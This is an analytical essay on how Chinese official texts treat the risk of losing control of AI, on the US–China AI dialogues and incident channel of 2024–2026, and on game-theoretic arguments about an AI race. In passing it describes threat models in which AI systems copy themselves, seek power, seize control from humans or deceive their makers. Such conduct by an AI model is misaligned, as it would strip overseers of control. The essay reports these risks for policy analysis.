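China joined the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and in 2026 President Xi Jinping was still telling the United States that AI must remain under human control. Chinese texts have described the danger of losing control of AI in increasing detail, from one obscure line in 2017 to a 2025 framework that makes preventing it a principle. Most of the texts also call for faster progress in AI, and those that describe the danger most fully are not binding.

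### Risk and speed in the official texts

Two Chinese words make these texts easy to misread. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a call for AI *anquan* can cover both preventing a model from escaping its operators and preventing a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party. *Kekong*, "controllable", can mean that people keep control of AI, or that China controls its own supply of chips and software. The official summary of a Politburo meeting in April 2025 uses *kekong* in both senses.

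| Text | On extreme risk | On development | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council's AI development plan, July 2017 | Research on "robot alienation" | World's main AI innovation centre by 2030 | Government bodies, as policy |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI should always remain under human control | Equal right of all countries to develop AI | Nobody |
| Party plenum decision, July 2024 | A system of AI safety oversight, without details | Support for AI as a strategic industry | Party and state officials |
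| Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Risk monitoring and emergency response | Catch up and gain an advantage | Party and state officials |
| Global governance action plan, July 2025 | Risk assessment and testing | Wider access to AI, especially for poorer countries | Nobody |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Preventing loss of control | Safety measures at each stage of development | Nobody directly |

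The 2017 plan listed possible harms to jobs, privacy, law and international relations. It called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". It also mentioned "robot alienation", which may refer to machines turning against people. Like the White House report of 2016, the plan left researchers to deal with any such danger.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for human control and for tests graded by level of risk. It also opposes "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", terms Chinese officials usually use for American limits on chip exports.

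The July 2024 decision came from a plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, and covered hundreds of reforms. Its clause on AI oversight is in a passage on public safety, near the provisions on food, medicines and biosecurity. According to The Economist, a study guide for officials went further, telling them to abandon growth that sacrifices safety and saying that AI would determine "the fate of all mankind". The guide is useful evidence because its readers were Chinese officials, not foreign governments.

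In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Georgetown University's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) shows that Xi gave most attention to self-reliance in chips and software. Business Recorder quoted him as saying, "We must recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts". He also wanted new laws and, according to China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments*, systems for monitoring the technology, assessing risks and responding to emergencies. The state newspaper's front-page report, *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), mentioned the hope of "first-mover advantage" in its subtitle but not the risks.

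Chinese leaders tend to say that safety makes faster AI development possible. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. None of the six texts contains a call for a pause or for limits on how fast capabilities grow. Specialists writing for DigiChina's *Forum* noted that the government has concentrated on spreading the technology through the economy, rather than giving key resources to "handpicked AGI champions".

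Premier Li Qiang presented the July 2025 action plan in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan. Only one of the Chinese plan's 13 points is mainly about safety. Li also proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

### The framework that names loss of control

The fullest official account of the danger comes from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already listed the risk that AI might gather resources, copy itself, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". Most of the many other risks it listed were more ordinary.

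Version 2.0 turned the entry into a principle. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily (2025) reported that he called this a "major leap" and named "the long-term survival of humanity" among the things the framework protects. The internet regulator published his commentary on its website, but the commentary isn't part of the framework. The framework's drafters included the national computer emergency centre, which works under the same regulator, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

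In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models among the technical experts and policy advisers behind the framework. They noted that the Party was still as concerned with controlling information as before. They called the framework a roadmap for standards. Regulators have used this committee's documents to decide what a safety assessment must cover, so parts of the voluntary framework could become compulsory in stages.

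Chinese companies already face binding rules on AI, but these mostly concern problems other than existential risk. Under a regulation in force since August 2023, developers of chatbots and similar services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The tests focus on illegal and politically sensitive content. Like the European law, the regulation generally does not cover systems that a company uses only internally. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but leaves the details to later rules.

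### Chinese scientists

Several leading Chinese computer scientists have given much stronger warnings than the official texts. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, said in 2024 that AI was a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons, according to The Economist. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who also works at Tsinghua, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. Yao and Zhang both signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in the short and long term.

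Yao and Zhang also helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", take steps to increase its power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. In Venice that September, participants asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to develop ways of verifying each other's safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could check.

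These statements are more specific than anything the two governments have agreed to. The rule about self-improvement would restrict development inside a company, which neither China's regulation nor the 2026 American accord does. But like petitions, the meetings attract people who already take the danger seriously. The participants also wrote the statements jointly, and a Chinese group working alone might have chosen other priorities.

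Other influential Chinese figures want China to develop AI faster. The Economist reported that Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute working on artificial general intelligence, compared AI in importance to the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and a satellite. The science minister, Yin Hejun, wrote that development was China's greatest source of security. Yao has more standing with the leadership than most academics, and Xi wrote him a letter in June 2024 praising his work. The letter shows that Yao has kept official favour despite talking about extinction, but not that Xi shares his view.

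There is little survey evidence on Chinese researchers. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. In 2023 the Asian group also gave a higher estimate of the risk of extinction than respondents as a whole. These figures suggest that Chinese researchers are no more dismissive of the danger than others. But the figures group respondents by where they took their first degree, and many who studied in China now work in the United States. "Asia" also includes India, Japan and South Korea. A survey in Chinese of people working at Chinese companies and universities would be a good test.

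### The talks from Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

The two presidents made more progress in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, since neither had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine. Still, both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting in nearly the same words, so each can quote it to the other.

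President Trump revived the talks on a visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two countries had agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote that the summit had moved AI into a "more pragmatic framework". Outside specialists were more doubtful, and DigiChina's *Forum* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

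Officials held the first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September 2026, as part of trade talks that also covered tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Diplomats and national security staff had led the earlier talks in Geneva. This time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and China's commerce ministry announced the result. Negotiating AI and tariffs together gives negotiators more to trade, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a concession on AI reflects concern about AI.

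Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" seventh. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that might stop disputes from escalating. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards during the visit and Trump resisted new curbs.

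The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. After a year in which AI agents broke into outside systems, a government whose networks were attacked by foreign software might need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements also left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold, either government can decide that an embarrassing incident isn't serious enough to report.

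### What each side says happened in Shenzhen

Ahead of the third Trump–Xi meeting of 2026, Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently.

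| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | Only in the American account | Only in the Chinese account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | Concern about Chinese misuse of AI | Objections to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | | |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | An agreement to call AI "super intelligence" | |
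| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI as a subject of the talks | Human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call for AI always to remain under human control |

In its only sentence on AI, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence records no agreement from Trump. It uses "artificial intelligence", although the White House had said in September that both sides would use the American term.

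The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports at least two versions from him: that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a human. A drone that picks its own targets after a general has ordered an attack would break the first rule but not the second. Xinhua's account mentions neither. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

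Unlike the 2024 Lima promise, the Shenzhen agreement did not appear in both written accounts, so it is weaker evidence of China's position until China confirms it. Bessent may still be right, since leaders often say things in private that a short official summary leaves out.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish guardrails for AI, but Trump gave no details. The same day he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. On 24 November a caption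 in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Three readings of China's statements

China's leaders may mean what they say about AI risk. The 2024 study guide, which was not written to flatter foreigners, is good evidence of this, as is the growing space that technical documents give to loss of control. A party that puts great weight on control of society also has its own reasons to fear a technology that nobody controls. But the top leaders' texts mention risk only in general terms. The detailed description comes from TC260's frameworks. The committee wrote the first one to implement Xi's international initiative and provided an English text, so even that framework is partly addressed to foreigners.

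A second interpretation is that China uses human control as a diplomatic theme. The timing fits, since China announced its initiative just before the Bletchley summit and its action plan just after the American one. Both offer poorer countries access to AI and a say in its rules, while the US government talks about winning the AI race. China's counterpart to the British safety institute, a network of existing research bodies, made its international debut at the Paris summit in February 2025. China may still be concerned about the risk, since governments commonly publicise the fears that make them look responsible.

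China openly wants to close the gap with the United States, but it doesn't seem to be relying mainly on safety talks to do so. A government that wanted to slow the United States down would probably propose a pause on the most capable models or a cap on computing power, and China proposes neither in its official texts. It calls instead for an end to barriers on technology, which would help it catch up by moving faster. Chinese officials also complained about these barriers in Geneva.

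These interpretations overlap, and different officials may have different motives. More declarations wouldn't help to tell the interpretations apart. For example, China could immediately accept the principle of human control that Andy Burnham proposed for the G20, because it has said nearly the same thing since 2023.

Actions that put China at a disadvantage would be more informative. If Beijing required its leading companies to test models for loss of control before using them internally, it would slow its own developers, which neither diplomacy nor a wish to hold back the Americans would explain well. If Chinese companies took the lead, that would test the third reading, because a government that wanted only to hold back the Americans should then lose interest in restraint. The incident channel could provide evidence soonest. A government interested only in appearances would be reluctant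 to warn its main rival about a failure in a Chinese model, because the warning would reveal a weakness.

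## The argument that a rival state would win

Some people who accept that AI could be catastrophic still oppose slowing down, because they expect China to carry on and win. Race framing means presenting AI development as a contest with a rival state that the slower side loses. As an argument against slowing down, it has three premises:

- A decisive lead is possible, so the first state to build far more capable AI would gain lasting dominance over the others.
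- The rival will not slow down, even if the other side does.
- Losing to the rival would be worse than the extra risk of catastrophe that comes from racing.

Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he has often heard people say America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't because China won't. Many of them first told him that they were not China experts.

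### From technological leadership to "we can't pause"

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more research funding, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. A government could take all these steps to stay ahead in an important technology without trying to build superintelligence.

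In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a more specific goal. It proposed "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China.

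Eric Schmidt came out against an American "Manhattan Project" for AGI in March 2025. With Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, he argued that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Two months earlier Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's two positions are compatible, since he could want the United States to win and still think a crash programme for superintelligence is reckless.

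Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the race argument to oppose slowing AI development. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). At the same event, hosted by the news site Breitbart, he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

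Eight days later, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, and by November he expected the two countries to exchange testing methods. His tone was softer, but this didn't contradict his earlier claim that China would never pause, because exchanging testing methods need not slow either country down.

American politicians of both parties talk about AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". The Biden administration used the race to justify restricting chip exports, while the chip maker Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Companies have also used the race to argue against regulation. Opponents of a 2024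 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies stand to gain from the argument, which is a reason to check its premises but doesn't make them false.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

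A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

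*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, which gives *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
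| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Enmity represents the belief that losing to a rival would be terrible, so in this model leaders who persuade themselves that nothing matters if the rival wins would take more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Teams that discover they are nearly tied have a strong reason to cut corners. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found an opposing effect, in which teams discover that they are far apart and may compete less hard. In its model, making everyone's capability public is more dangerous than keeping it private only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

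One result of the 2013 model supports the argument that America should stay well ahead. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, so a team with a larger lead takes more precautions. But the teams choose only once, and they can't make an agreement or respond when a rival slows down.

### A game between two states

A simpler invented game shows when a state should race. Two states each choose to race or slow down, and the prize is worth 100. They split it equally if they make the same choice, and if only one races, it gets the whole prize. If there is a catastrophe, neither gets the prize and each loses *L*. The chance of a catastrophe is 30% if both race, 20% if only one does and 5% if neither does.

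If both race and *L* is 200, each can expect

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 200 = −25.

The same calculation gives the other payoffs:

| | *L* = 200 | *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | −25 each | −55 each |
| Both slow down | 37.5 each | 32.5 each |
| Only one races | 40 for the racer, −40 for the other | 20 for the racer, −60 for the other |

When *L* is 200, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. A state that races gets −25 instead of −40 if the other races, and 40 instead of 37.5 if the other slows down. Both therefore race and get −25, although both would have got 37.5 by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Bessent's reasoning. A promise to slow down wouldn't help by itself, since each state would gain by breaking it.

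When *L* is 300, each state does best by matching the other. Racing is still better if the other races (−55 instead of −60), but slowing down is better if the other slows down (32.5 instead of 20). Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They think it describes superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that cares most about survival would prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expected its rival to race.

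The first game changes to the second when *L* is about 217. Above 350, slowing down is better whether or not the rival races. A state that believed *L* was that high would have a reason to slow down alone, as Geoffrey Irving thinks AI companies can.

China behaves the same way in all three cases, and only the severity of a catastrophe changes. Beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is have a similar effect. If *L* stays at 200 but the three chances of catastrophe rise by half, to 45%, 30% and 7.5%, slowing down is always better. Two officials who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about racing because they hold different views on how likely or how severe an AI catastrophe would be.

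The states may also disagree with each other. If one believes *L* is 200 and the other believes it is 400, the first races and the second slows down alone. Advocates of racing fear this outcome, and it gives a worried state a reason to share its evidence of danger with its rival.

The exact numbers shouldn't be relied on much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise cautions that only the order of the outcomes matters in its own payoff tables. Still, other models also find that accounting for existential risk changes the results. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, Root (2026) concluded that including existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

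### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues that China is not in a race to superintelligence and that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They argued that the government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports, and that the real race to AGI was between American companies.

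Chinese plans support much of this. A Transformer article based largely on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a national AGI project would probably require. Other writers describe similar priorities. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) stresses domestic uses that officials can monitor and steer, and Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) stresses cheap models that China can export.

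The case has since become harder to make. Thompson cites leaked remarks from an investor meeting in May 2026, which revealed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November, Chinese company leaders were openly discussing self-improvement, and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression was that these companies had come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

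The two sides are partly discussing different actors, since Ó hÉigeartaigh's best evidence is about the Chinese government and the replies are about companies. American companies are racing without a state programme like the Manhattan Project, so the lack of one in China doesn't show that Chinese companies would stop if American ones did.

The race argument also applies if China isn't racing, because a Chinese company with no interest in superintelligence could keep improving its products and overtake an American company that had stopped. How soon depends on the size of the American lead. If the United States is about a year ahead, as Trump estimated in September, it could lose several months and still be in front. China also has far less computing power. Chorzempa said that Chinese companies see themselves as "fast followers" and expect to reuse American work on alignment and security. If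 they advance partly by following, they would slow down somewhat when the leader did.

China's leaders might also come to want a slowdown for their own reasons. On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and it may not reflect government policy. Bessent's claim that China won't pause is plausible but untested, since the United States has not publicly offered to pause if China does.

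### How much a lead would be worth

A lead in AI would be decisive only if it let one nuclear power overcome another. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for this. First, AI would have to bring a sudden leap in military strength, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. Second, it would have to stop the rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons, for instance by finding all its submarines and mobile launchers or by making a missile defence that stops every missile.

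Sheehan told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find this very hard to believe, and the political scientist James Fearon expects that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. An essay from the Lowy Institute argues instead that Chinese developers would probably follow soon after American ones. The United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

The two-state game depends heavily on this premise. Suppose a state that races alone gets 75 of the 100 points and the slower state gets 25. With *L* at 200, the lone racer's payoff falls from 40 to 20, and the slower state's rises from −40 to −20. Slowing down is then better whatever the other state does. For racing to be better whatever the other state does, *L* must now be below about 83, where the earlier threshold was 217. Someone who doubts that a lead would be decisive can still think a race makes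 sense, but only if they believe the danger from AI is fairly small.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that if superintelligence would let America dominate China, China has a reason to attack American data centres before superintelligence exists. They add that the sudden leap in capability that would make a lead decisive is also the situation in which people are most likely to lose control of AI. These objections are strong because they rely only on what advocates of racing already assume. They show that racing is very dangerous, but they don't show that losing would be safer.

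Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a lead is itself a safety measure, since "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He said America could use part of its lead to work on alignment, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The 2013 model gives this some support. But Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's argument assumes China wouldn't start a war first and that an American government would choose to spend its lead on safety. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what a country would do with AGI if it had a year or two before its rival caught up. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the leader to slow down at some point, so its supporters should be able to say when.

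The harm of losing the race depends on what the winner would do. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. A permanent dictatorship over the whole world would be an existential catastrophe, so weighing it against extinction is reasonable. But an American government or company with sole control of superintelligence could also become impossible to remove. The forum post *China won't win the AI race* sketches a case for racing when countries can't coordinate, but calls that case sloppy. It adds that such a race would be "tremendously regretful" and that people should do what they can to coordinate their way out of it.

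### Checking that the other side has slowed

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and examines what an agreement would take.

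In the two-state game, whether a state should slow down depends on *L*. When *L* is 300, it should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 29% chance that the other state will too. When *L* is 250, the chance has to be above 67%, so inspections that raised a state's confidence from 50% to 80% would change its decision. When *L* is 200, a state gains by racing even if it is certain the other will slow down, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

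Fudenberg and Koh model two companies over time and note that the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each company keeps advancing until it decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced one has gone. If the risk becomes high enough and each company can immediately see the other stop, both stop by a definite point. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone.

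If news of a stop arrives very slowly, both companies may race until disaster strikes. Each company may also suspect that its rival would never stop, and when trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can do harm, because each company may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. An agreement to stop on the same date would reduce the temptation to wait.

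Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Arms inspections have worked under those conditions before. But the conditions fit a secret government project better than the AI industry of 2026, in which companies develop frontier models as commercial products. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

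The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, companies would be open about everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work. This would make cheating harder to hide, but it would also show each country the other's research methods, and the country that was ahead would give away more.

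Inspectors would need different access under different agreements. To verify a limit on the size of training runs, they would mostly need to monitor large data centres. Amodei wants a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. To verify that, inspectors would need to know how a company's own staff are using the model, which is much more intrusive.

### Whether talk of a race starts one

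Rendall and colleagues warn that if American talk of a race takes hold, China may feel compelled to join one. The direct evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

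Calls to slow AI development can also look like part of the race. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported in September that Chinese experts thought Americans on both sides of the debate about slowing down wanted to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and was relaying China's state-run Global Times, so the report is better evidence of Chinese state media's position than of what Chinese experts believe.

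It is hard to tell how much effect talk of a race has had by itself. American fears of a race began partly as a response to China's 2017 AI plan, so the influence has gone both ways. The United States has also restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which gives China a reason to build up its own industry whatever Americans say. But the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government was not consistently racing.

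*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how competition affects people's choices. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a risk for the person who chose it, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The study concluded that unsafe choices can come from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as appetite for risk. A real AI catastrophe would also harm people who had chosen safety, so real competitors have even less reason to be careful than these participants did.

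That experiment measured behaviour in a game, not opinions about policy. No published experiment seems to have tested whether hearing about a race with China makes people less willing to slow AI down. An existing survey could easily include one. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what pace of progress they preferred, it told them to assume that all projects would change speed equally. A new survey could repeat the question, giving a random half of respondents that same assumption and telling the other half that only American projects would slow down. The difference between the two groups would show how much of the opposition to a slowdown depends on whether rivals slow down too.
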